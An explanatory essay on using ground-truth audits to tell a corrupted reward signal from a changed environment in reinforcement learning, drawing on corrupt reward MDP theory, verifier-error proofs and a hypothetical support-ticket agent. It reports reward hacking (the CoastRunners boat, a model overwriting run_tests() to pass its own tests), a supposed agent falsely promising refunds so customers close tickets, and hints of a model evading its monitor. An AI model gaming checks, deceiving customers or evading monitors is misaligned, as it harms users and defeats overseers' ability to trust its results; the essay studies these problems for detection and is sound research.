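# Using ground-truth audits to tell a corrupted reward from a changed environment

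## Reported reward, true reward and the two explanations

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward that stands for how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. In practice the reward comes from a sensor, a test suite, a log or a person with a rating form, any of which can go wrong. A drop in the average reward therefore has two possible explanations. Either the environment has changed and the program is doing worse, or the program is doing as well as before and the reporting has broken. In a ground-truth audit, someone finds out which by taking a sample of cases, independently establishing how each one turned out, and comparing the findings with the recorded rewards.

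### Rewards, policies and Markov decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which a learning program, called the agent, interacts with everything outside it, called the environment. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its current situation, using a rule called a policy, which may include some randomness. The environment responds with a new situation and a reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

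The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action; the longer history adds nothing. Under a policy π, the probability of any particular record of states, actions and rewards is then a product (after a starting term) with three factors per step:

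π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a) × P(reward | s, a, s′)

The policy supplies the first factor, the world's dynamics supply the second, and the source of the reward supplies the third. In the plain MDP, the agent maximises this reward, and there is no separate true reward. Murphy warns that a user may specify the reward badly, so that an agent maximises it without doing what the user intended, but the model has no symbol for this mismatch.

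### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, supplied the symbol. Their corrupt reward MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, a transition function T, a true reward function r(s), and a corruption function C. The corruption function takes a state and the true reward in that state, and returns the reward that the agent receives:

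r̂(s) = C(s, r(s))

The true reward r is the outcome's worth by the designers' standard, whether or not anyone observed it. The reported reward r̂ is the number that reaches the learner. (Everitt and colleagues write a dot over the true quantity and say "observed" for "reported".) In a state where the reporting works, C returns r unchanged. The designers want the policy to maximise r, but it can use only the history of states, actions and reported rewards. Letting rewards depend on the state alone loses little generality, because the state can be expanded to include the action.

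The reward channel is everything that turns a true outcome into a reported reward, including sensors, graders, logs and human raters. Reward corruption is a systematic difference between the reported reward r̂ and the true reward r. Most learning methods cope with a noisy channel, one that errs upward as often as downward, because the errors average out. Systematic errors remain however much data is collected, so more data of the same kind only makes the learner more confident in a wrong estimate.

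Reward corruption does not require deliberate tampering. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, giving it the maximum reward for as long as it stands there. The corruption function C maps every true reward to 1 in the shower state and leaves rewards in other states unchanged. Earlier work mostly studied wireheading, in which an intelligent agent hijacks its own reward channel. C can also represent wireheading and ordinary software bugs.

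Another of their examples is a real case in which nothing malfunctioned. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes this to faulty reward shaping. Small rewards on the way to the goal were meant to make learning easier, but they changed which policy was best.

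This counts as corruption if the true reward r is defined by what the designers intended, even though the game counted its points exactly as programmed. The designers intended the boat to win races, so circling in the lagoon earns no true reward, and the points the boat collects there are a gap between r̂ and r.

A small simulation by Everitt and colleagues shows how wide the gap between reported and true reward can grow. An agent moves around a grid with one good tile, worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile, with a reported reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles are worth 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, had an average reported reward of 0.92, which would look like success on its own, but an average true reward of about 0.01. The agent had settled on the corrupt tile and left it only when the set-up forced a random move.

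### What can move the average

The long-run average of the reported reward has a simple form. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, then

average reported reward = sum over all states of d(s) × C(s, r(s))

and each thing that can move the average has its place in the formula. The world enters through r, and through d as well, because the transition function helps to determine which states come up. The channel enters through C. The policy enters through d alone: it changes no outcome's worth and no sensor's accuracy, but it decides which cases the agent meets, and so how much weight each one gets. The boat's score rose for that reason. The targets and the scoring stayed as they were, and the agent moved into the part of the water where they were most generous.

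From here on, a changed environment means a change in how the world responds to actions, in which cases arrive, or in what outcomes are truly worth. Researchers often build such changes into test problems. *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (2023) uses one environment in which the rule for earning rewards flips every 5,000 trials while the transitions stay fixed, and another in which the transitions switch while the reward rule stays fixed. Both are genuine changes in the environment, and a good agent should adapt to them.

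In the original corrupt reward MDP, T, r and C are unknown to the agent but fixed. Everitt and colleagues list a corruption function that varies over time among their open questions. The simplest way to model a channel that breaks at some point is to treat the periods before and after the break as two separate corrupt reward MDPs and ask which of their parts differ.

### A support agent and its "resolved" flag

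In an invented example, a company has a software agent that answers customers' support tickets. The true reward r is 1 if the reply solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. The company can't observe r directly, so it trains the agent on a reported reward r̂, which is 1 if the log shows that the customer closed the ticket and 0 otherwise. The automatic check that supplies r̂ is called a verifier.

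At baseline the agent truly solves 78% of tickets and the flag reads "resolved" for 80%. The extra 2% are customers who gave up and closed the ticket anyway. These are accepted errors, wrong responses that the verifier passes. The opposite mistake, a solved ticket with a flag of 0, does not occur at baseline. For a yes-or-no reward like this one the bookkeeping is short:

reported rate = true rate + wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected

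with every term a share of all tickets. The gap is the reported rate minus the true rate, 2 points at baseline. The disagreement rate is the share of tickets on which flag and truth differ, and it adds the two kinds of error where the gap subtracts one from the other.

A change in the agent's policy can change its true success rate. Suppose that 80% of tickets are routine and the agent solves 88% of those and 38% of the hard remainder, which gives the 78% overall. If the agent learns to pass half of the hard tickets to human staff, its true success rate on the tickets it keeps rises to about 82%, even though the customers, replies and flag stay the same. Cases A and B below hold the policy fixed, so any change must come from the world or the channel.

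In case A, the share of hard tickets rises from 20% to 30%, perhaps after a product launch, and the true rate falls to 73%. The flag makes the same 2% of errors as before, so it reads 75%.

In case B, a fault in the logging software loses some customers' closing clicks. The agent still solves 78% of tickets, but 5% of all tickets are now solved but flagged 0. With the usual 2% that are accepted errors flagged 1, the share of tickets flagged 1 is again 75%.

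In case C the true rate falls to 73% while the flag stays at 80%, because accepted errors have risen to 7%. This can happen by chance, if tickets get harder just as more customers lose patience and click "close". It can also result from training, because the agent is rewarded for closed tickets. If a certain kind of reply gets tickets closed without solving anything, training will favour that reply, as in the boat race but on a smaller scale.

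| Share of all tickets | Baseline | Case A: harder tickets | Case B: logging fault | Case C: hidden decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly solved | 78% | 73% | 78% | 73% |
| Wrongly accepted | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Wrongly rejected | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Flag reads "resolved" | 80% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Gap (reported minus true) | +2 points | +2 points | −3 points | +7 points |
| Disagreement rate | 2% | 2% | 7% | 7% |

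The company sees only the fourth row. On that row A and B are the same event, and C is no event at all.

### Why the diagnosis matters

In case A the agent should relearn, because its old policy suits a mix of tickets that no longer arrives. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) studies methods for this situation, in which an agent forgets outdated estimates of what its actions are worth. One of its test problems is a lunar-landing game with two pads, in which the correct pad switches at random moments. The agent's observations don't show the switch, but the reward starts to favour the other pad. The right response is to trust the reward and drop the old policy.

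The same response does damage in case B. The agent solves 78 of every 100 tickets, but 5 of those 78, about one in sixteen, are recorded as failures. If the lost clicks all come from one version of the mobile app, the agent's replies to those customers will seem to work badly, and it will abandon replies that were solving their problems. The agent should ignore the signal until someone repairs the log. The opposite mistake does as much harm in case A, where a company that blames the log and freezes training leaves its agent at 73% for good. Noticing a real change but naming the wrong cause is called misattribution (statisticians call it false isolation), and it can be worse than noticing nothing, because somebody then acts on the wrong explanation.

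An alarm on the reward record cannot tell the two explanations apart. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives statistical tests for a fall in an agent's mean reward that can fire even partway through the first episode. Applied to the flag, such a test should go off equally in cases A and B, since the flag falls by 5 points in each. It should not go off in case C, where nobody notices anything even though 27 in 100 customers go without help. Seven of those 27 are recorded as satisfied, and the agent keeps collecting rewards for them. Interpreting the flags more cleverly does not solve the problem in general, since Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can learn the true reward from such reports without some assumption about the corruption.

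The missing information is in the first row of the table, and someone has to collect it. An audit independently establishes the true reward for a case whose reported reward is also on record. For the support desk, a member of staff who has not seen the flag might read the ticket, call the customer and find out whether the problem went away. Both values must come from the same ticket, because comparing them gives evidence about the channel. A phone survey whose answers couldn't be matched to tickets would estimate how well the agent is doing, but it couldn't show which flags were wrong. These calls take time, and a company that could make one for every ticket would not need the flag, so it audits only a share of its tickets, called the audit rate.

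Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar idea, a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of some situation, possibly one it is not currently in. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the shower robot the true reward for standing in the shower. The agent learns from these evaluations, whereas audit results can also go to the people who run the agent and decide whether to retrain it or fix the log. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback could have stopped its boat from going round in circles. Everitt and colleagues caution that the evaluations may themselves be biased or may reach the agent through a faulty sensor.

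## Why the reported record alone cannot decide

In both case A and case B, 75% of tickets are flagged "resolved". A short proof shows that when two explanations predict the same reports, the company cannot tell them apart by studying the record more closely, even if it looks at the order of the failures or at how the agent changed its replies afterwards.

### Same reports, same histories

Take two explanations of one record. Under one of them the true reward is r and the corruption function is C. Under the other they are r′ and C′. Both have the same transition function, and both give the same reported reward in every state:

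C(s, r(s)) = C′(s, r′(s)) for every s

At each step, three factors make up a history's probability, and all three are the same under both explanations. The policy factor is the same because a policy can depend only on states, actions and reported rewards. The transition factor is the same by assumption, and the reward factor is the same by the equation, since only the reported reward enters the history. So every possible history, however long, has the same probability under both explanations.

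Any analysis of the record, from a chart of weekly averages to a neural network that reads the logs, is a function of the history. If a test raises the alarm 90% of the time when the channel has broken, it also does so 90% of the time when the world has changed in a way that makes every history equally as likely as it would be under the broken channel. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. Here that ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same. A company that thought a logging fault was twice as likely as harder tickets before it looked at the flags should still think it twice as likely after seeing ten million flags.

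Suppose the support desk's log contains only flags and tickets are independent. Then a particular sequence of n tickets, k of them flagged "resolved", has probability 0.75^k × 0.25^(n−k) in both case A and case B.

Real logs contain more than flags, and some of the other data can help. The proof needs two explanations that agree on everything visible, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always sees correctly which state it is in. If the log labelled hard tickets as hard, the company would see their share rise from 20% to 30%, which no fault in recording clicks could cause. Often, though, nobody can tell that a ticket is hard until the reply has failed. Patterns in the flags are weaker evidence. A drop confined to one version of the mobile app suggests a logging fault, but an update that broke something for those customers would also cause it.

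### The mirror image

Everitt and colleagues use this kind of tie to bound how well any agent can do. They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for its actual environment. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the environments the agent might be in. In their Theorem 11, the true reward and the corruption function can be anything, with reward values evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

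The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, which turns the true reward upside down and adjusts the corruption function to compensate:

r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s)  and  C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

In the mirror image, the reported reward is C⁻(s, 1 − r(s)), which equals C(s, r(s)), the reported reward in the original. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.

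In the original with the largest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m, the agent's regret is M − G. In its mirror image, the best achievable total is t − m, so the agent's regret is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them must be at least half of that.

The factor of one half is there because an agent can hedge. Suppose it can stay in either of two states, one of which always reports 1 and the other 0. If it stays where the report is 1, it collects all of the true reward or none of it, depending on which environment is real. If it splits its time evenly, it collects t/2 in either environment, and no policy has a better guarantee.

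For the support desk at baseline, the mirror image is a world in which the agent solves 22% of tickets and the flag is wrong on 98% of them. Nobody would believe this, but only because we know how customers behave, since the flags give no evidence against it. An obvious objection is that the theorem depends on absurd possibilities. Everitt and colleagues largely concede this, calling the result unsurprising because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between reported and true reward. They then consider much more favorable conditions.

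### A few corrupt states are enough

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues concerns two ideal Bayesian agents. One maximises expected reported reward. The other maximises expected true reward and treats the reports purely as evidence. The designers may know that some states are safe, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states misreport. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes. High true rewards are common among the risky states. For instance, at least half of them have a true reward of 1/2 or more. If q is 2 or more, there are classes of environments that meet these conditions in which both agents do almost as badly as possible, with average regret per step approaching 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

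Suppose ten risky states report rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent explores them all and settles on a favourite, presumably the one that reports 1.0. The same ten reports would also arise if the favourite were truly worth 0.1, the state that reports 0.1 were truly worth 1, and the other eight reports were accurate. Only two reports would be wrong, which the conditions allow. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it settles on the same state and collects 0.1 per step where 1 was available. The proof's only assumption about the Bayesian agent is that its prior beliefs leave it with a single favourite once it has seen every state, and almost all priors do.

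An agent can limit the damage without resolving the tie. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose reported reward clears a threshold, and stays in the one it picked. Under the same conditions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable threshold keeps the agent's average regret below about 0.06. In their grid world, Q-learning ended up with a true reward of about 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.2 averaged 0.38 when the grid had one good tile and 0.74 when it had four, though results varied a great deal between runs. The agent never learns which tile is corrupt, but it avoids relying entirely on the highest reported reward.

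### Before and after a change

These theorems hold the reward and corruption functions fixed in time. The company's question is about a change and so needs the two-period model, with reports r̂₁ in period one and r̂₂ in period two:

| | Reported reward |
|---|---|
| Period one | r̂₁(s) = C₁(s, r₁(s)) |
| Period two, if the environment changed | r̂₂(s) = C₁(s, r₂(s)) |
| Period two, if the channel broke | r̂₂(s) = C₂(s, r₁(s)) |

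The two explanations for period two predict the same reported rewards whenever C₁(s, r₂(s)) = C₂(s, r₁(s)) in every state s. For any new true reward r₂, this equation holds if the broken channel C₂ returns in each state what the old channel C₁ would have returned for r₂. Every change in the true reward can therefore be matched by a channel fault that produces the same reports. The reverse holds wherever the old channel reported the true reward, because r₂ can then equal the broken channel's reports.

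Case A fits the middle row if the hard tickets look like routine ones, because their arrival then has the same effect as a fall in the value of the replies. Case B fits the bottom row. A company that had phoned every customer before the change would know r₁ and C₁ exactly, but it could not use that knowledge to choose between the explanations, because both already include those values.

The table keeps the transitions the same throughout. In Example 21, Everitt and colleagues describe a case where a corrupt state and a different set of transition probabilities explain the same observations equally well. The example uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets no reward signal and has to infer what a human wants from the human's actions. There are two states, s₁ and s₂. The agent can go to either one, or it can let the human's action influence where they end up.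 Each time it lets the human influence the outcome in s₂, it sees the human act to stay in s₂, but half the time they end up in s₁.

The human may want s₂ and fail half the time when trying to stay there. Or the agent may misperceive the human's actions whenever it is in s₂, and the human may be trying to get to s₁ and succeeding half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that thinks faulty perception is less likely will conclude that the human wants s₂ and stay there permanently, which is the worst it could do if the human wanted s₁. Trying again from s₁ doesn't help, because the human's action there doesn't affect whether they move to s₂.

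### The complete training record

A training run records much more than states and flags. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) examine whether this extra material can reveal a broken reward when a language model earns a reward of 1 for a response that passes a verifier, such as a set of tests for code. They assume that the verifier stays fixed during training and never rejects a correct response, so its only mistakes are accepting incorrect ones. The support desk has this form at baseline and in case C. The paper's record is deliberately generous and includes every prompt, response and verifier label, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

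Their Proposition 4.1, on detection, compares a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. If the same training program starts in both worlds with the same random choices, both runs pick the same prompt, produce the same response, receive the same label and make the same update. Their records therefore match after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. A monitor that reads only the record raises the alarm equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Access to gradients doesn't help, because the program computes them from quantities that are the same in both runs.

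Even when some accepted responses are known to be wrong, the record cannot be used to identify which ones (Proposition 4.2). For any division of the accepted responses into correct and wrong, swapping the two groups makes each correct response wrong and vice versa, but leaves the record unchanged. A monitor's guess about any given response is therefore wrong at least half the time under one of the two divisions.

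A company might settle for a correction to training that makes accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer. Proposition 4.3 rules out guaranteeing even this from the record alone. Suppose the support agent gets tickets closed in two ways, with detailed instructions and with soothing apologies. If the instructions solve problems and the apologies wear customers down, training should shift towards instructions. In the swapped world, the apologies solve problems and the instructions wear customers down, so the same shift does harm. Moya and colleagues apply this result to a common precaution, a penalty for straying far from the model that training started with. The penalty limits how much the rate of accepted errors can change, which is useful if the rate was low at the start, but it does not guarantee that the change is an improvement.

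These limits assume that the verifier never rejects correct responses, but they also hold without that assumption, because dropping it adds possible worlds and removes none of those in the proofs. The assumption that the verifier stays fixed narrows the scope more, because the propositions then cover a constant flaw, such as a missing test, but not a fault that begins partway through training. Moya and colleagues also stress that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. Knowledge of the task can rule out the swapped world, and so can audits, which they later use to correct training.

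### Two ways to score the same data

Researchers also score learning algorithms differently depending on whether the environment changes or the reward is corrupted. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, each with its own average reward. Work on non-stationary bandits lets those averages change and usually scores the learner on the current rewards. Work on corrupted bandits generally keeps the true averages fixed and lets something alter the rewards before the learner sees them. *CRIMED* (2023) defines regret by the uncorrupted rewards, which the learner never observes directly. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) also keeps the usual regret for fixed reward distributions, even though an adversary may alter the observed rewards.

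Suppose the support agent has two standard replies, with reported success rates of 80% and 70%, and the better one's reported rate suddenly drops to 60%. Over the next 1,000 tickets, one learner switches to the other reply and another stays put. If the drop is real, the learner that stayed solves about 100 fewer tickets than the one that switched. If the flag is faulty and the reply still works 80% of the time, the learner that stayed solves about 100 more. The reported data are the same in both cases, so which learner scores higher depends on whether the researcher has decided to treat the drop as real.

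*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which introduced the corrupted model, does not follow this pattern. It lets the learner keep the altered reward as its actual payoff and computes regret from altered rewards. One of its motivating examples is a website that recommends restaurants. Competitors may post fake reviews, or construction next door may make a restaurant less pleasant for a while. The model counts both as corruption. In the terms used here, the fake reviews are corruption, but the construction is a changed environment because people really do have a worse dinner.

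Lykouris and colleagues can treat the two alike because their guarantee depends on the total amount of alteration and is intended for small totals. Regret on altered rewards and regret on unaltered rewards can differ by at most twice that total. Their algorithm runs several learners side by side, some fast but easily thrown off by altered rewards, others slower but exposed to only a fraction of the alterations. The bound on its regret grows in proportion to the total. In case B, the lost clicks alter 5% of tickets by a full point each. This comes to 500 points after 10,000 tickets and keeps growing at the same rate, so a guarantee of this kind puts almost no limit on regret.

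### Assumptions that break the tie

These proofs all require that both explanations remain possible, so any assumption that rules one out leaves only the other. The simplest is that the channel never changes. If the company assumes that the flag's errors stay at 2%, a fall to 75% can only mean that the agent is solving fewer tickets. Ordinary learning algorithms rely on this assumption implicitly. Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can recover the true reward if it can cross-check each state from enough other states. Other researchers have looked for assumptions that don't require an outside measurement of the truth.

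Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true rewards vary smoothly and corruption does not. Someone supplies a distance d between states, and the true rewards of any two states may differ by no more than the distance between them:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Reported rewards can violate this limit, and the method assumes that corrupt states violate it more severely than uncorrupted ones. The algorithm ranks all states by either the number of violations or their total size. Starting with the worst, it marks states as corrupt until it reaches one that has no violations with the states still unmarked. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this finds exactly the corrupt states.

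They tested the detection step on a five-by-five grid in which the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. Two corners had a true reward of 6 but a reported reward of 11. The tiles beside them were worth 6, and the limit allows a difference of only 1. A standard learning algorithm headed for a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection step it earned 64, as much as an agent that could see the true rewards, although it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to get there.

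The result depends on the distance being right, and it is hard to say how far apart two kinds of support ticket should be. Even with a good distance, the method would miss a fault that loses 5% of clicks evenly across all kinds of ticket, because the rates for neighbouring kinds would fall together and still vary smoothly. It could also mistake a genuine change for a fault. If one product stops working, the flags for its tickets will drop sharply while those for similar products stay the same.

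Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, look for evidence inside the learner. Their Monitor-Trust-Regulator design adds a second loop to ordinary training. The monitor tracks how much the policy drifts between updates, how consistently it prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. At regular intervals, a clustering step sorts experiences into stable and unstable and gives each experience a trust weight between 0 and 1. The regulator multiplies each experience's effect on learning by that weight. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner's internal dynamics carry slowly varying information about how credible its experience is, and the method works only if that is true.

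The main test used a simulated running robot and replaced 30% of its rewards with random values. The average return over five runs rose from 805 to 854, a small gain given the spread of over 100 between runs, but the worst result improved from 383 to 634. This corruption is fairly mild because the average reward is still 0.7 times the true one plus a constant, so the best behaviour stays the same. The gain was larger, from 1,054 to 1,914, when the random values appeared only in one region of the robot's states. The trust weight also moved sensibly, falling during a corrupted phase, recovering afterwards, and staying moderate when the noise was unbiased.

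In a separate test on image labels, Zhang and colleagues swapped some labels for the first 30% of training and then restored them, and the network's accuracy recovered to about 98%. A measure of the network's uncertainty separated training steps with swapped labels from clean ones with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But uncertainty normally falls as a network trains, so some of that score may only reflect the difference between early and late training.

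The assumption about internal dynamics is plausible for erratic rewards, which keep pulling the policy in different directions, but much less so for a channel that is consistently wrong. An agent that has settled on a tile whose reported reward is always 1 has a very steady policy, so a measure of steadiness would presumably rate that experience as trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about adversaries who adapt to the method.

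The trust weight also cannot be used to distinguish corruption from change, because the program computes it from the same record as everything else. In one experiment, the robot received the negative of its true reward for the first 30% of training and the true reward from then on. If the robot's task had instead reversed at that point, it would have received the same numbers, and its trust weight would have fallen and recovered in the same way, even though its early rewards were accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not run that comparison. All their experiments corrupt the feedback while leaving the environment unchanged.

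## What makes a check independent

The proofs in the last section pair two explanations that give every possible record the same probability. An audit can distinguish them if it adds a reading whose probability differs between the two. When the support desk phones its customers, 73% should say the problem went away in case A and 78% in case B, although the flag reads 75% in both.

The callers can make mistakes and still be useful. Suppose they write down the wrong answer for 5% of customers, whether the problem was solved or not. They then record "solved" for 70.7% of tickets in case A and 75.2% in case B. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, so the company needs more calls to see it. It survives because the callers' error rate is the same whether or not the logging software is losing clicks. If a is what the caller records, the requirement is

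P(a | r, fault) = P(a | r, no fault)

A check is independent of a fault if, once the true outcome r is fixed, the fault doesn't affect the caller's record. A check can be independent of one fault but not another. Lost clicks don't affect a phone call, but a mix-up in the customer database does if the same database links tickets to customers in the log and supplies the numbers that the callers dial.

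### Learning about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues trace the trouble in ordinary reinforcement learning to what they call self-observation. The agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if a short circuit inflates the reward in the shower, no report from elsewhere ever contradicts it. Their remedy is decoupled feedback (Definition 17). In state s, the agent receives a pair

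⟨s′, r̂ₛ(s′)⟩

where s′ is a randomly drawn state, possibly a different one, and r̂ₛ(s′) is the reward of s′ as reported in s. The report may be blank, written #, if the agent cannot learn about s′ from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about another state is blank.

This helps only under Everitt and colleagues' assumption that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report describes. Water in the robot's sensor garbles every report the robot receives in the shower, including those about the kitchen, but a report about the shower is intact if the robot receives it in the kitchen. As before, the designers may know that some states are safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

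Their Example 18 has two states, s₁ and s₂, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the value of s₁, then that of s₂.

| | Reports received in s₁ | Reports received in s₂ | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the same pair in both places. That pair must be correct, because otherwise the reports in both places would be false, which is impossible under the assumption. The ordinary agent gets only one report about each state, and either could be false. It can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both reports false.

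Two observers are enough here because they happen to agree. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which. Theorem 19 therefore has a stronger condition. The agent can learn the whole true reward function if, for every state, it can observe that state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. The proof uses a majority vote. Among 2q + 1 observers, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and give the same answer. Under this condition, the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero, whereas in Theorem 16 such an agent did almost as badly as possible.

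The theorem shows that learning is possible, but it doesn't provide a practical schedule. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until it has collected every report from every place. The bound on the expected time is 4 × D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and D is the longest expected trip between two states. With ten states, four actions and a longest expected trip of five steps, the bound is about 21 billion steps. Auditors can learn much faster by choosing what to look at. For the support desk, the phone line corresponds to the safe state, because someone can use it to find out about a ticket without going through the log.

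### Observers that share a fault

Theorem 19 takes q as given, but a shared fault can make q much larger than it appears. Suppose the company checks the flag against its dashboard, the nightly backup, the weekly report and the agent's training file, and all five agree on every ticket. Their agreement would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but if all five copy the click log, one lost click corrupts them all. Then q is 5, and a safe majority would need eleven sources.

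Extra observers also help less when their chance errors overlap. If three observers each misjudge 10% of tickets independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, but if they all misjudge the same tickets, the majority is wrong on 10%, the same as a single observer. In the extreme case, every observer is corrupt in a consistent way, and Everitt and colleagues note that without further assumptions an agent cannot tell this from a world with no corruption.

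An overlap can be hard to spot. An auditor might read each ticket and recognise the customers who gave up, but check the log to see whether the customer closed the ticket. In case B, she would also count the 5% of tickets with lost clicks as unsolved. She would record 73% solved, 2% wrongly accepted and none wrongly rejected, the same figures as in case A. The company would then conclude that tickets had become harder and retrain the agent on faulty flags.

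### Checks that the agent can influence

In case C, suppose the agent's replies falsely assure 5% of customers that a refund is on its way. These customers believe the agent, close their tickets, and tell a caller the next day that the problem is solved. The callers honestly record 78% solved and a gap of +2 points, as at baseline, so the company concludes that nothing has changed. Checking the payment records would expose the missing refunds, because nothing the agent writes to a customer alters those records.

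*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong, shows why it can be useful to keep a check out of the model's reach. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and rewarded answers that passed a function called run_tests(). They left a loophole that let an answer overwrite run_tests() with its own version. Before training, the model used or tried to use this loophole in 0.09% of answers. In every run without a safeguard, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards it cheated on about 79% of evaluation problems.

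The ground-truth monitor checked every answer against the original tests and flagged those that passed only the model's own version of the tests. The developers then either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or left the flagged answer out of the training update. They made two less accurate monitors by flipping some of the ground-truth labels so that 90% or 70% were correct. They also tried a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a second language model as a judge.

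With the ground-truth monitor, cheating stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. These models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the developers. With the 90% monitor and a penalty, cheating averaged 15%, because it rose sharply in one of the three runs.

Even when a monitor is wrong only 10% of the time, cheating can still earn a model more reward than an honest attempt at a problem it can't solve. If the reward and the penalty are both 1, and the monitor is equally likely to misjudge any answer, a cheating answer nets 0 when the monitor catches it and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.1. An honest wrong answer earns 0, or −1 if the monitor flags it by mistake, which averages −0.1.

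Accuracy alone did not predict how much the models cheated. The probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training, yet its penalties held cheating at 0%. The judge was correct about half the time but caught 85–95% of cheating answers, so its penalties still gave some protection. Because it also flagged so much honest work, the models became considerably worse at programming. Across the monitors, lower accuracy went with worse programming. With only three runs of each set-up, the comparison between an 80% probe and a 90% monitor is weak evidence.

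The most worrying result for an auditor is that the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training in the runs where a model learned to cheat despite a probe or judge. In one run the answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The developers had too few runs to establish that the model was learning to evade its monitor, but one would expect this when training rewards whatever the monitor misses. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the later error rate, even if agents don't behave differently when they expect a check.

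### Outcomes that arrive late

Some repairs take weeks to confirm. Suppose the company waits four weeks before calling to check that the problem has not come back. When the flag drops to 75% this week, the newest audits cover last month's tickets, of which the agent truly solved 78%.

If an analyst subtracts last month's audited rate from this week's flag rate, she gets a gap of −3 points. This matches the gap in case B, so if the real cause is harder tickets, the company will try to repair a log that works. Comparing each audited ticket with its own flag is more careful and gives the usual gap of +2, which is correct for last month. But if she takes that as evidence that the log is sound today, she will blame the tickets even in case B.

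Delay can also change the outcome being checked. If a software update in the third week breaks a repair that had been working, a caller who asks only whether the problem is gone will record a failure. The original flag then looks like an accepted error, and the company blames the channel for a change in the world. The caller should ask whether the repair ever worked and when it stopped.

The company could call a second group of customers after two days. This would give quicker evidence, provided the company knows how often a two-day answer still holds after four weeks. It would have to learn that from older tickets, and problems from harder tickets may come back more often.

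### Standards that move

The support desk aims to solve customers' problems, and customers can change their minds about what counts as solved. Suppose customers used to accept a workaround on 5% of tickets but now want a proper repair. They stop closing those tickets, so the true rate is 73% and the flag shows 75%. This is a changed environment, and the agent should adapt. An auditor using last year's checklist still counts the workarounds as solutions. She records 78% of tickets as solved and 5% of all tickets as solved but flagged 0, so the company looks for a logging fault that does not exist.

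Updating the checklist is hard because people's judgements also vary for no good reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison around 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to be answering more or less at random. Models trained on the choices of people with the least stable judgements became less accurate over time.

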